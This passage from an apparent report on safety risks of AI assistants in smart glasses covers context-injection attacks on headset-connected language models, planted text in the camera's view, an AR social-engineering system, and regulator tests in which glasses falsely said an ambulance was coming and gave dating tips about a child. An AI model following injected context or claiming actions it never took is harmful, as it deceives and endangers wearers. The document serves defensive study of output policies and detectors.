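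Regulators could avoid these difficulties by measuring what people miss. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested this by having 24 drivers follow another car on a closed road while reading text messages aloud from a head-up display. The drivers also had to report the car's brake light, child-sized mannequins and small wooden targets beside the road. The messages had one, two or three lines, so the test could show whether drivers noticed more when messages were shorter. Regulators could use a similar course for walkers to compare different glasses, and it would work for earbuds too.

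The drivers in that test knew what to look for, so the test would probably underestimate how often people miss a real surprise. A test with a true surprise can use each participant only once, because afterwards they are on the lookout. To reliably detect an increase in misses from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 people with the display and another 90 without it. A company selling millions of glasses can afford a test of that size, but not for every change to the assistant's software.

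## Who or what could turn the assistant against its wearer?

A provider that counts its commissions as benefits is only one reason why an assistant might recommend a café to someone on an escalator. A stranger could have tampered with what the assistant sees, another company's software could have interfered, or the model could simply have made a mistake. The wearer hears the same voice in every case. There are five sources of harm, and they differ in what they control:

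- Outsiders are people with no authorised access to the device. They control parts of the wearer's surroundings, such as signs, sounds and what they themselves say. If the device has poor security, they may control some of its functions too.
- Third-party code is software from another developer that runs inside an app. It controls whatever the app and the operating system share with it.
- The provider controls the model, its instructions, the information it searches and its updates. Advertisers control whatever the provider sells them, such as a place among the recommendations.
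- An employer that issues the device decides who wears it, when and for what work. It may also write some of the assistant's instructions and keep the records.
- The model produces each answer. It can harm the wearer with nobody directing it, through an error or through an aim that it picked up by accident in training.

A safeguard protects the wearer from a source only if that source can't switch it off. Suppose the provider runs a second program on its servers that checks each message before the glasses show it. The program might catch a stranger's trick or an invented train time, because the provider wants to stop both. It would not catch a paid recommendation that the provider had set it to allow. Likewise, a safeguard that an employer administers doesn't protect the wearer from that employer.

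### Strangers and other people's software

In September and October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses and found that someone nearby could connect to several of them without the owner's login details, take photos and videos, and retrieve recordings that the owner had not yet moved to a phone. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), a summary of the authority's report by the anoni.net community, adds that one pair made a recording without the user noticing. A stranger who operates the camera can see what the wearer sees, but can't necessarily change what the assistant says.

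An attacker may be able to change what the assistant says without controlling the device. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on four systems that connect a headset, phone or pair of glasses to a language model. The systems ran on Meta's Quest 3 headset, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, Android and Microsoft's HoloLens 2, and used Llama and GPT models.

All four systems had the same weakness. Each answered the wearer's request using context, such as a camera image, nearby sounds or the virtual objects already in view, and other people or programs could alter part of that context. The attackers altered it without changing the model or needing to replace the request, and the model treated the altered context as a reliable description of the situation.

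| What the attacker changed | When the model ran | What it produced | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| System events that other programs can detect | On request | Speech | Confusion, no usable answer, danger |
| The real surroundings | On request | Speech | Confusion, danger |
| The virtual surroundings | Unprompted | Images | Confusion, no usable answer |
| Virtual objects | In advance, while building content | Program code | Confusion, no usable answer, data theft, unauthorised changes to the scene |

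The five possible results overlap with the three risks to the wearer. Confusion includes false prices and advertisements that a competitor has inserted, which are forms of manipulation. Danger includes a virtual object that hides a warning about an allergy or an obstacle, which is a form of omission. An attack that blocks answers altogether is easier to notice because the wearer is waiting for a reply. Data theft and unauthorised changes to the virtual scene can be harmful in themselves, and stolen information about where people look could also help someone manipulate them later.

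Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's code is in a useful software library that a developer adds to an app in good faith, for instance to get ready-made 3D models. Browsers and phones often isolate such code from the rest of the program, but game engines such as Unity, which many developers use to build headset apps, often let all the code in an app share the same scene. The library in these attacks couldn't access the app's private functions or cancel the wearer's request, but it could change enough of what surrounded the request to spoil the answer.

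An outsider could manipulate the assistant without getting any code onto the device, by placing text where its camera will read it. For example, somebody could post a notice in a station hall, worded to mislead the assistant, that most passengers would ignore. The traveller would then hear a stranger's message in their own assistant's voice, with no sign of where it came from.

Proactive assistants call the model more often than assistants that wait for a wake word, which gives an attacker more opportunities. But they do so in the background, where the attacker can't easily tell when a call occurs, whereas a wake word makes the timing more obvious. It is therefore unclear which design is safer.

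Zhang and colleagues also built a trial defence, but it covers only the attack through generated program code. For the other three attacks, they offer guidelines to developers. Those three include the two attacks on spoken answers, which matter most to people whose glasses have no display. Wearers therefore still depend on developers, who added the malicious library because they didn't know what it did. The attacks are proofs of concept, so they show that the weakness exists in quite different products, but not how often anyone exploits it.

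### When the other person has the assistant

An outsider can also bring an assistant of their own. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAR, a system that helps someone wearing AR glasses with social engineering, which means tricking the person they are talking to into giving up information or access. SEAR combined images and sound from the glasses with public information about the other person. A language model then suggested what the wearer should say and adjusted its suggestions to each reply.

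Sixty people took part in 180 conversations set in places such as coffee shops and networking events. Afterwards, 85% were willing to accept a call from the person they had met, and the researchers counted 93.3% as susceptible to a phishing email.

These percentages are better evidence of trust than of successful fraud. Bi and colleagues focused on the face-to-face conversation and treated the later calls and emails as a separate stage. Neither percentage by itself shows how much the glasses contributed, since many people would take a call from anyone they had enjoyed talking to. Participants in an approved study also have good reason to assume that the strangers they meet there are harmless. The system relied on profiles built from people's posts and pictures, so it would be less useful against someone with little public information. The researchers list gaps in authenticity among the system's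 limitations.

Even so, SEAR comes close to the feedback loop that Rosenberg describes, with a person speaking the lines. It also shows a limit of safeguards for wearers. If the traveller at the station meets a friendly stranger who is using such a system, restrictions on the traveller's assistant won't affect the stranger's. The traveller's assistant might warn that the stranger seems to know a surprising amount, but it would probably also give false warnings about people who really do know the traveller, such as old classmates.

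### The provider and its advertisers

The provider has far more control over the assistant than any outsider. Meta could change what the assistant tells millions of wearers by adding one line to the instructions on its servers. In the book experiment, an instruction to promote certain titles redirected about a third of shoppers' choices.

An advertiser normally has only the influence that the provider sells. It can sometimes bypass the provider, for example by planting text on websites that the assistant is likely to search. The advertiser is then acting as an outsider, and the provider has strong reasons to stop it, including the lost revenue.

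Some evidence suggests that wearers can't always take companies' assurances at face value. Makers of the glasses in the Dutch tests had said that recording should be impossible when something covers the recording light, which alerts people nearby. When the testers covered the lights, all but one pair kept recording. One pair sent data to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore.

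*Eyes Wide Open*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers into Meta's glasses. Employees of a Kenyan subcontractor said they routinely viewed intimate footage from the glasses, including wearers in bathrooms and bedrooms, while labelling it to train Meta's AI models. Meta says its privacy notice discloses that people may review recordings. The G7 data protection authorities' *Compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026) notes a growing number of such reports.

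All of this concerns what happens to recordings, and some of it may be carelessness. It shows that a company's description of its own product can be wrong on points that matter, and that wearers are unlikely to find out by themselves. It doesn't show that any provider has secretly steered its wearers. The claim about the recording light was unusually easy to test, since it took only a sticker, but an outside tester has no equally simple way to find out whether the assistant's instructions favour a particular café.

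### Glasses that an employer issues

When an employer issues smart glasses to a courier, two companies control the assistant. The provider runs the model, while the employer decides when the courier wears the glasses and what the assistant should get done. The courier and the employer both want the parcel to reach the right door, but they are more likely to differ over pace, breaks and overtime.

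The courier knows that the glasses serve the employer, so an instruction to go to the next address is not deceptive. It would be manipulation if the assistant said that most colleagues finish the street before taking a break when the employer had made that up. The assistant could also leave out that the last three deliveries are voluntary overtime, or tell the courier to hurry when they are halfway down a wet staircase.

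Someone who bought their own glasses can mute them, take them off or switch to another brand. The courier may need permission to mute or remove the glasses and has no say over the brand. Whether a worker can refuse the device altogether depends mainly on the contract and national employment law.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives some help. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), explains that the GDPR is likely to apply once people use glasses beyond a personal context, for example to film employees or customers. An employer would then need a legal basis for recording its couriers or the people they meet. But the GDPR covers personal data, so it gives a courier firmer grounds to object to a recording than to a misleading remark about colleagues' breaks.

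*A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that limits on smart glasses at work may be easier to base on existing trade secret and confidentiality rules, or on general workplace policy. That makes sense for glasses that employees bring to the office themselves, but an employer that issues the glasses would be relying on its own policy to restrain itself.

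Interruptions may be the most practical thing for a worker to refuse. A mute button that the employer can't override or hold against the person who presses it would protect a courier on the stairs without stopping deliveries. It wouldn't help with what the assistant leaves out, but workers are better placed to notice omissions than a traveller alone in a station, because several couriers probably get the same instructions on the same day and can compare what the assistant told them.

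### An ambulance that nobody had called

The Dutch authority's most alarming result may have involved no bad intentions. It tested two of its six pairs of AI camera glasses in staged situations where poor advice could hurt someone. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair said several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had contacted the emergency services. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), a local news report on the findings, quotes the authority's warning that such an error could fatally delay help.

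One plausible explanation is that language models learn from many texts about emergencies, in which somebody usually says that help is coming. A model can continue such a scene convincingly and report a call that it never made. The mistake gave the wearer a false belief and took the place of the one instruction they needed, which was to call 112. A phone's call log could have shown that the assistant had not called anyone, but a person giving chest compressions can't stop to check it.

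The authority found other failures:

- The glasses made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets.
- They misinterpreted warnings about extreme weather.
- In another test, they failed to heed safety warnings on toys for young children.
- One pair gave dating tips to a tester who showed it an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date. When he stressed the large age difference, it advised him to ask how old she was, a spokesperson said in Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). That failure mainly endangers a child, not the wearer.

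The authority acknowledges that the glasses can be valuable to people with poor sight or limited literacy, but these people find it hardest to check whether the assistant has misread a leaflet.

These tests show that serious errors occur in products people can buy, but they don't give an error rate, because the authority chose situations where a mistake would be dangerous and two pairs are too few to represent the market. The six pairs cost from under €100 to over €500, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register, and a spokesperson declined to link any result to a price. The authority also withheld the brands, saying it had tested only a sample. Buyers therefore can't use the results to choose a safer pair, and other researchers can't check whether a later update fixed the problems. The authority advised consumers not to buy AI camera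 glasses for general use for now. In *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticises the authority for leaving them on sale.

An unintended aim would be harder to find than an error of this kind. Errors can go in any direction, but an aim pushes many answers the same way, and each one may look reasonable. One example would be the system that learns to prefer flashing messages because it counts every glance as a success. Another would be a model that learned from wearers' ratings to tell them what they like to hear.

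Finding such a tendency takes many observations. Suppose an assistant should recommend each of two equally good cafés about half the time, but recommends one of them 60% of the time. A tester would need about 200 independent recommendations to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the tester would not know whether the cause was a commission, a planted review or an accident of training. Finding out would require access to the provider's instructions, contracts and training records.

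### Five sources and three risks

Every source could produce all three risks, and the table gives one possible example of each. The ambulance example is under manipulation because the false statement would deceive the wearer, even though nobody meant it to. The employer examples are inferred from what an employer controls, but researchers have produced several of the others, or something close to them, in tests.

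| Source | Manipulation | Selective omission | Attention capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | A misleading notice makes the assistant say that a café has closed | Planted text pushes a product recall out of the answer | A stranger sets off alerts while the wearer crosses a road |
| Third-party code | A false price appears beside a product | A virtual object hides an allergy warning | An app fills the view with moving images |
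| Provider and advertisers | The assistant praises a sponsor's lemonade as if it were the best choice | It doesn't mention the cheaper water | It delivers a paid café tip on an escalator |
| Employer | It invents a figure about colleagues to discourage a break | It leaves out that the last deliveries are voluntary | It tells a courier to hurry on the stairs |
| The model's errors or unintended aims | It says that an ambulance is coming when nobody has called one | It skips a warning in a medicine leaflet | It learns to flash messages because people look at them |

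## Can the operating system limit what an assistant shows and plays?

An operating system can stop an app from covering a pedestrian or filling the wearer's view, but it can't easily check whether what the app shows is true. An output policy is a rule that the operating system enforces on what an app may show or play, and when. The operating system is a natural place for this safeguard because every app has to go through it to reach the display or speakers. A malicious library can interfere with the app that contains it, but it has much less power over the operating system.

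*Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) presents Arya, the first prototype that enforces such policies on AR apps.

### How Arya works

The design assumes that the device's hardware, drivers and operating system are trustworthy, but that apps may be malicious, faulty or under an attacker's control. It guards against apps that cover another app's content or important real objects such as traffic signs, or that startle the wearer with virtual objects that appear suddenly.

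Arya handles each virtual object in five steps:

1. Sensors record the scene.
2. Programs called recognisers find particular kinds of things in the recording, such as people, road signs and flat surfaces.
3. An input module gives each app only the items it needs. For example, a game that places creatures on tables receives the positions of flat surfaces, but not the video.
4. The app asks Arya to create, move or change a virtual object.
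5. An output module checks the object against the policies, changes it if necessary and sends the result to the display.

Other researchers had proposed recognisers to protect privacy. Arya also uses them to work out what a virtual object is covering.

To limit what an app shows, the operating system has to handle each virtual object separately. *How to Safely Augment Reality* (Lebeck, Kohno and Roesner, 2016) compares this approach with two simpler ones. If the system gives each app a window, as on a desktop computer, it can't control what the app draws inside. If apps can draw anywhere, the system can't stop them from covering a pedestrian. When the system handles objects separately, it can fade a single game creature in front of a person and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

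Each policy pairs a condition with an action. For example, if a virtual object covers a person, Arya limits the object's opacity to 0.2, on a scale from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Conditions can refer to the object's properties, its position relative to real or virtual things, or the wider situation, such as whether a car is moving. Policy writers must choose from a fixed set of conditions and actions, because if they could write arbitrary code, a bad policy could freeze the system or do as much damage as a bad app.

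Actions can only make an object less intrusive, for instance by shrinking, slowing, fading or removing it. This keeps policies from conflicting. If an app requests opacity r and the active policies set upper limits t₁ to tₙ, then

opacity = min(r, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Arya gives each object the lowest opacity that any policy allows. If one policy allows 0.5 and another 0.3, the object gets 0.3. The order of the policies therefore doesn't matter, and no two policies can make an object flicker between states. To guarantee this, Arya doesn't let policies move objects, since moving one off a pedestrian might put it over a road sign. Arya can hide a warning that covers a pedestrian, but it can't shift the warning to one side.

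Lebeck and colleagues describe the design as fail-safe because even a malicious policy can only remove content. But this could still endanger users if the content is a collision warning rather than an advertisement.

Arya checks some policies only when an app makes a request. It checks others on every frame, because a person can walk behind a virtual object that hasn't moved. Any limit set by these per-frame checks also applies to new requests, so an app can't show a forbidden object for even a single frame. Arya tells the app that its limit has changed but not why, because the reason might reveal that someone is standing there.

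The researchers wrote ten policies. Most adapt existing guidance, including Microsoft's advice to HoloLens developers, US guidelines for in-car displays and a Portland guideline on trees that block road signs.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Object moves faster than a set speed | Slow it to that speed |
| Object is within a set distance of the wearer | Make it invisible |
| Object fills more than a set share of the display | Make it invisible |
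| App tries to fix an object to one spot on the display | Refuse to create it |
| Vehicle is moving and the object is a text message or similar | Make it invisible |
| Object covers a pedestrian or road sign | Make it invisible |
| Object covers an exit sign | Make it invisible |
| Object is more transparent than a set level | Ignore the wearer's input on it |
| Advertisement is not on a real billboard | Make it invisible |
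| Object covers another app's object | Make it invisible |

### An arrow, an advertisement and a pedestrian

Suppose the traveller leaves the station wearing glasses that can hold images in place. A navigation app draws a solid arrow above the pavement, and a shop's app floats an advertisement nearby at an opacity of 0.9. One policy caps opacity at 0.2 for anything that covers a person, and another caps it at 0 for anything that covers another app's object.

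| Moment | Arrow | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| The street is empty | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A pedestrian walks behind both objects | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The traveller steps sideways, and the advertisement now overlaps the arrow | 0.2 | 0 |
| The pedestrian leaves | 1.0 | 0 |

At the third moment, the advertisement's opacity is min(0.9, 0.2, 0) = 0. It stays at 0 even if the shop's app requests full opacity. When the pedestrian leaves, Arya notifies the navigation app that its opacity limit has risen, and the app makes the arrow solid again.

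The result depends on which object is in front. If the shop places its advertisement just behind the arrow, the arrow covers the advertisement, so the same policy hides the arrow and leaves the advertisement visible. Arya can apply a policy to only some apps, which would solve the problem if the system could identify which apps were advertising. Lebeck and colleagues also suggest giving priority to safety-critical apps, but their prototype doesn't do so.

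### What the tests measured

The researchers tested Arya in computer-generated scenes of a home, a car and an office, which stood in for the real world. They wrote two apps for each scene and designed most of them to misbehave. In the home, a virtual cat raced about and a virtual spider stayed in the middle of the view wherever the wearer looked. In the car, advertisements covered pedestrians and messages popped up during the drive. The policies stopped all of this. The tests covered every policy except the one on input to transparent objects, because the prototype had no meaningful user input.

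To measure the slowdown, the researchers placed 500 overlapping objects in front of the wearer. Every object moved and broke the policy under test on every frame. The last column gives the extra time per frame, calculated from the frame rates.

| Policy in force | Frames per second | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | – |
| Speed | 51.3 | under 0.1 ms |
| Covering a pedestrian or road sign | 49.0 | 1.0 ms |
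| Distance from the wearer | 48.0 | 1.4 ms |
| Input on transparent objects | 43.8 | 3.4 ms |
| Covering an exit sign | 43.7 | 3.4 ms |
| Share of the display | 39.2 | 6.1 ms |
| Covering another app's object | 32.3 | 11.5 ms |

Two policies needed different set-ups. Keeping advertisements on billboards lowered the frame rate from 32.6 to 30.7 frames per second. Refusing to create objects fixed to the display raised it from 4.6 to 57.7, because refusing an object takes less work than repeatedly creating and deleting it.

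The last policy in the table takes a lot of computation because Arya has to trace lines of sight between virtual objects. The first version ran at under two frames per second until the researchers removed repeated calculations. Even the improved version would be too slow for a modern headset under this load, because this policy alone would use most or all of the time per frame recommended in Google's *Android XR app quality guidelines*, which is about 11 to 14 milliseconds.

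But few apps show 500 objects at once. In a more realistic test, one to four apps shared 48 objects, and seven policies together had a negligible effect on the frame rate. Running several policies at once also added less overhead than the sum of what each added alone.

These figures leave out the hardest part of the job, which is recognising people and signs in camera video. The simulation supplied Arya with their exact positions, so the researchers didn't measure how long recognition would take or what mistakes it would make.

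### People, meanings and missing facts

On a real street, a recogniser will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and the advertisement in front of that pedestrian will stay opaque. It will also sometimes mistake a coat on a stand for a person, causing the system to hide something unnecessarily. Lebeck and colleagues suggest that recognisers output a confidence level with each detection and that the system combine these levels over several frames.

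How sure the system must be that a person is there before it hides a virtual object depends on the harm each mistake would do. If covering a real person is 99 times as bad as hiding an object needlessly, the system should hide the object whenever the chance that a person is there exceeds 1%. Virtual objects would then vanish often, and annoyed wearers might turn the policy off. Constant recognition would also drain the glasses' small battery, and many current glasses have no known spatial sensing to work out what an image covers.

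Better recognition of people and signs wouldn't help with false content, because Arya controls when and where an object appears but not what it shows. It blocks a spider fixed to the display but allows the same spider on the kitchen table. It would also allow a small false price beside a product, or a dishonest advertisement on a real billboard. The 2016 paper suggests that the system could restrict what appears over road signs to objects that follow an approved template. That might work for translated signs, which have a limited range of wording, but an assistant's answers can contain almost anything.

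Arya can't supply missing information either, because every action it takes removes something. If the assistant doesn't mention the cheaper water, limiting the size or opacity of virtual objects won't reveal it. Arya could undo one kind of omission, though. On a pass-through headset, an app can hide an exit sign by painting matching wall over it. The painted wall is a virtual object covering an exit sign, so Arya would make the wall invisible and the sign would reappear. This only works for objects on the protected list, and only if the recogniser receives the original video.

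Arya also cannot protect wearers from the company that runs the operating system. On Meta's glasses, Meta also provides the assistant, so it could restrict a café's app while exempting its own assistant's paid recommendations for cafés.

### An equivalent for sound

Limits on images would not protect people whose glasses have no display. Lebeck and colleagues left sound out of their design, but asked whether there is an audio equivalent of making an image partly transparent, so that a sound would not have to be blocked altogether.

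Turning the volume down is not a very good way to limit an assistant's speech. A half-transparent arrow still points the right way and lets the wearer see the person behind it, but speech at half volume may be too quiet to understand and still distract the wearer, who strains to hear it. Pausing is often better if the system does it in the right place. If the system cuts off "Don't take the 14:52, it no longer stops at your station" after the first few words, the wearer may get no useful information. If it cuts the first word, the advice is reversed. The system would need to pause between sentences or repeat the whole sentence later.

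An audio version of Arya would also need recognisers for sirens, horns, station announcements and people speaking to the wearer. A siren is fairly distinctive, but recognising that an announcement concerns the wearer's train requires understanding the words, and by then part of the announcement is over. The system could store the last few seconds of sound and replay them, but a replayed horn would come too late to warn the wearer.

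Sealed earbuds need limits on what they remove as well as on what they add. Arya's principle of moving towards an unaltered view also works for sound, with a maximum volume for the assistant and a minimum amount of outside sound. When several policies apply, the system would use the lowest maximum and the highest minimum. For a siren, it would silence the assistant and turn off noise cancellation. Sounds loud enough to damage hearing would need an exception, so sound policies couldn't avoid conflicts quite as neatly as Arya's.

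Current platforms leave most of these limits to developers and wearers. Google's *Design principles* for its AI glasses advise developers not to let an app's volume block out the surroundings. Meta's safety guide for its Ray-Ban Display glasses tells wearers to choose a volume that keeps them aware of their surroundings in potentially hazardous situations.

### Marks, confirmations and education

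Wang and colleagues argue that Arya misses the deceptions in their Vision Pro study because it doesn't account for what objects mean. They propose adding provenance marks, controlled by the platform, that identify virtual items and the program that made each one. The headset would record whether each object in view came from its scan of the room or from an app. It could also restrict each software library to particular objects, so that a library for measuring app use couldn't draw blocks on a table.

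Permanent marks on everything would spoil films and games, so the researchers suggest showing them for work and relaxing them for entertainment. Eighteen of the 26 participants supported varying the marks by situation. Wearers could also switch to a view without any app content whenever they wanted to check something.

A second proposal is to require confirmation before a virtual object triggers an important action, like the prompt a phone shows before an app can use the camera. The operating system would draw the prompt, because a compromised app can't be trusted to show it. Someone who touched a fake block would then see the prompt before the advertisement started.

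Wang and colleagues also want to teach people that a headset can deceive them. Practice might help a little, as one participant who saw through a disguise said that it made the later ones easier to work out. But some people still mistook cloned blocks for real ones at the third encounter. The researchers expect education to have a limited effect without the other two measures.

They didn't build or test any of these safeguards, but their results suggest how well each would work. The table compares Arya's policies, provenance marks and confirmation steps for the four types of deception.

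| Deception | Arya's policies | Provenance mark | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned block | The distance policy could hide it, along with useful objects within reach | Would probably prevent the mistake | Would stop the advertisement, but not the wasted reach |
| Phantom obstacle | The distance policy could hide it as the wearer approached | Would correct the few who thought it was real, but not most detours | No effect |
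| Disguised bin | Only with a new policy that protects bins | Would help only if it also showed that a real object lay underneath | No effect |
| Altered shirt | Only with a new policy against overlays on products | Would identify the logo as virtual, but many people knew that already | No effect on a purchase made outside the headset |

Provenance marks work by correcting false beliefs, so they do little when people act on things they already know are virtual. Sometimes knowing what was virtual didn't change how an object looked. One participant confirmed that the fruit on the file tray was virtual but still saw the tray as a fruit basket.

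Confirmation steps have a narrower use because they depend on the wearer touching or selecting something virtual, and only the cloned blocks required that. When the wearer walks around a box or picks up a real shirt, the system has nothing to confirm. If the system required confirmation for every virtual object, people would also soon approve the requests without reading them.

Removing an overlay would do more than labelling it, since a labelled logo could still make a shirt more attractive. The view without app content would therefore work against all four deceptions if people used it, but none of the participants initially suspected an attack, so they would have had little reason to use it. The system could instead hide overlays automatically at important moments, such as when the wearer is about to buy something. That would protect people who suspect nothing, but it would also hide honest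 price comparisons just when they were useful.

### What current platforms enforce

Google's notification filter is the closest thing to an output policy on AI glasses. Google's *Understand notification behavior for audio glasses and display glasses* describes the conditions an app's phone notification must meet before the glasses present it. The notification needs a title and one of the two highest importance levels, and the phone can't be in Do Not Disturb mode. The wearer must also have allowed notifications from that app on the glasses, a setting that is off by default except for apps on a "Suggested" list.

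This protects wearers from interruptions, because most apps need permission to use the glasses. But none of the conditions concerns what the wearer is doing, so a message that passes the filter can arrive while the wearer is on an escalator. Live updates, such as a taxi's progress, can also wake a sleeping display when their status changes.

Meta controls access to the display differently. It opened its Ray-Ban Display glasses to outside developers in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens display glasses to developers with two SDK paths*. According to Meta's *Display access overview*, the wearer must start each session, and one app then has exclusive control of the display, although the system can interrupt for calls and other priority events. Apps that use this route build their screens from text, images, buttons, icons, video and simple layouts.

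Giving one app the whole display prevents apps from covering each other's content, so Meta doesn't need Arya's most computationally demanding policy. It also means the traveller can't see an arrow from one app and a shop's offer from another at the same time. But the system doesn't check what an image means, so an app could still display a false price.

Developers can also write web apps for these glasses. According to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a wearer who turns on developer mode can add one by entering its web address or scanning a code. Meta plans to accept submissions for its own listings but doesn't yet. Its developer policy of September 2026 bans "misrepresentations", covert recording and malicious damage to the device, but has no rule on covering the wearer's view or favouring a sponsor. Meta enforces the policy by acting against a developer's app or account, usually after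 someone has noticed a problem.

The Ray-Ban Display can detect high-speed motion and switch to sound only, but the wearer has to turn this feature on. It resembles Arya's policy on messages in a moving car. Meta's safety guide warns that images may block the wearer's view and tells people to compare walking directions with posted signs.

Closed headsets enforce more limits, mainly to stop people from walking into walls. Apple says the Vision Pro sets a boundary around the wearer during fully immersive experiences and gradually reveals the room when they cross it. The wearer can also double-click a dial to switch from immersion to a view of their surroundings, which is close to the check Wang and colleagues propose.

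80 Level's *Details on Apple Vision Pro's Approach to VR Playspace Boundaries* reports that, according to Apple's documentation, the system also makes all displayed content translucent when a person moves more than about a metre. Yet Wang and colleagues' participants, wearing the same headset, walked around a space eight metres long and still stepped aside for virtual boxes. The limit therefore either has exceptions or has changed. Apple's *Immersive spaces* explains how developers can place unbounded content in a person's surroundings.

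Meta's *Boundaryless and contextual-boundaryless safety best practices* (2025) gives developers for its headsets advice that closely resembles Arya's policies. It recommends fading virtual content when the wearer moves fast or approaches a wall, and keeping large virtual objects off the floor, where they could hide tripping hazards. Arya would apply such rules to every app, whereas Meta relies on each developer to follow them. Google's quality guidelines for headsets and wired glasses cover flashing lights and motion sickness, but not virtual objects that hide people or signs.

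According to Meta's *Distribute and grow*, apps on its headsets may not run advertisements without a written agreement, apart from certain social media apps and apps that give access to an existing service. This rule is stronger than a label because it keeps most advertisements out, but it applies to outside developers and not to Meta.

Outside services may soon reach wearers without needing their own app. Meta is testing connectors that let its assistant use another company's service during a conversation. A café chain could use one to supply opening hours and take orders, and the wearer would hear the result from the assistant. Limits on display access and phone notifications wouldn't cover that conversation. A provenance mark for it would have to be audible. For instance, the assistant could name the café chain as its source, but Meta would decide when it did so.

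## Can an independent check catch misleading or missing output?

A second AI model can catch many misleading overlays by comparing the scene with and without them, but in everyday use most of its alerts would probably be false. The model is much worse at noticing what an assistant left out. Audits covering many wearers could reveal omissions and slanted selections, but only after the fact.

### Comparing the scene with and without the overlay

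Arya can't judge what virtual content means. That judgment works best with two images from the same moment: the raw camera image and the augmented image, which includes the virtual content. A pass-through headset already has both. With clear lenses, the real scene and the virtual content combine only in the wearer's eye, so software has to estimate the augmented view from the camera image and the display's output.

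Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, present a system that detects virtual content blocking something important:

1. A vision-language model in the cloud examines the raw image and names the object that most needs attention, such as a stop sign.
2. Two smaller models on a nearby server find that object and trace its outline.
3. Software compares the raw and augmented images to find the virtual pixels.
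4. If virtual pixels cover at least a quarter of the object, the system makes the virtual content translucent.

Arya protects a fixed list of objects, whereas ViDDAR chooses which objects to protect based on the scene. For example, a stop sign needs protecting on a road but not on a shop shelf.

ViDDAR classified 92.15% of 306 image pairs correctly, using GPT-4o as the cloud model. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o whether the virtual content blocked the object, accuracy fell to 81.04%. They chose the one-quarter threshold after examining the same images, so ViDDAR's accuracy may be slightly overstated. On a phone, the system responded in 533 milliseconds on average, but that excludes the first step, a call to the cloud model that typically takes more than six seconds. In the prototype, the user has to start this call, and a hazard that appears between calls might not be on the list.

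A second version of ViDDAR looks for content that misleads without blocking anything, such as a virtual plant that makes a smart speaker look like a flowerpot. It reports a problem only if the virtual item lines up with the real one, matches its visual style and misrepresents what the real item is. The check took 9.62 seconds, and the published rates imply that it caught 37 of 44 misleading images and wrongly flagged 13 of 70 harmless ones.

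A later detector looks for changes to a scene's meaning. For *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) made 452 pairs of short videos, 241 of which contained an attack. In one, a virtual stroke turned motorway exit 3 into exit 8. In another, a food label's "traces of nuts" became "traces of milk". The detector extracts the text from both views and gives it to a vision-language model along with the images. The model describes the real scene and the virtual content, assesses how one affects the other, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The detector was right 88.94% of the time and took 7.17 seconds on a phone.

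The detector's results depended heavily on how its instructions described the user. With the standard instructions, which described the user as hard to fool, it caught 215 attacks and flagged 24 of the 211 harmless videos. When the researchers described the user as easily fooled, it caught 228 attacks but flagged 125 harmless videos. The standard instructions also say that obviously virtual content won't affect the user. That assumption is doubtful, since many participants in the Vision Pro study chose a shirt for a logo they knew was virtual, and the detector would probably not flag that logo.

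Some checkers receive only the augmented view. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models could spot virtual items that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "Restroom is on the right". Half of the 312 headset videos contained a contradiction. GPT-5 classified 88.14% of the videos correctly but took 19 seconds, while GPT-4o classified 84.62% correctly in about seven. This method would miss a false price that contradicts no other virtual item.

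Newer models would probably improve on all these results, but the tests cover only images, which is a bigger gap. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) lists attacks involving sound as future work. A checker for earbuds would have to compare the microphone recording with what the earbuds play. For example, it could translate a station announcement a second time and compare the two translations.

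### Scoring the distortion

*Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how badly an overlay distorts a scene, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show. A vision-language model describes the important objects in a scene and how they relate. Each object becomes a point in a graph, weighted by importance, and each relation becomes a line. Software converts every description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings.

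The system builds graphs from unaltered views first and compares later views with them. If Sim is the similarity between an object's old and new embeddings, then

distance = √(1 − Sim)

A missing object gets a distance of 1. Even when nobody has tampered with the scene, the model words its descriptions differently each time, which gave an average distance of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The system therefore measures how unusual a distance d is:

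Z = (d − 0.32) / 0.11

An independent check might raise an alert when Z exceeds 2, which corresponds to a distance above 0.54. In a demonstration with a farm drone, an altered route scored 3.6, a fake control panel 2.9 and a deleted map 6.2.

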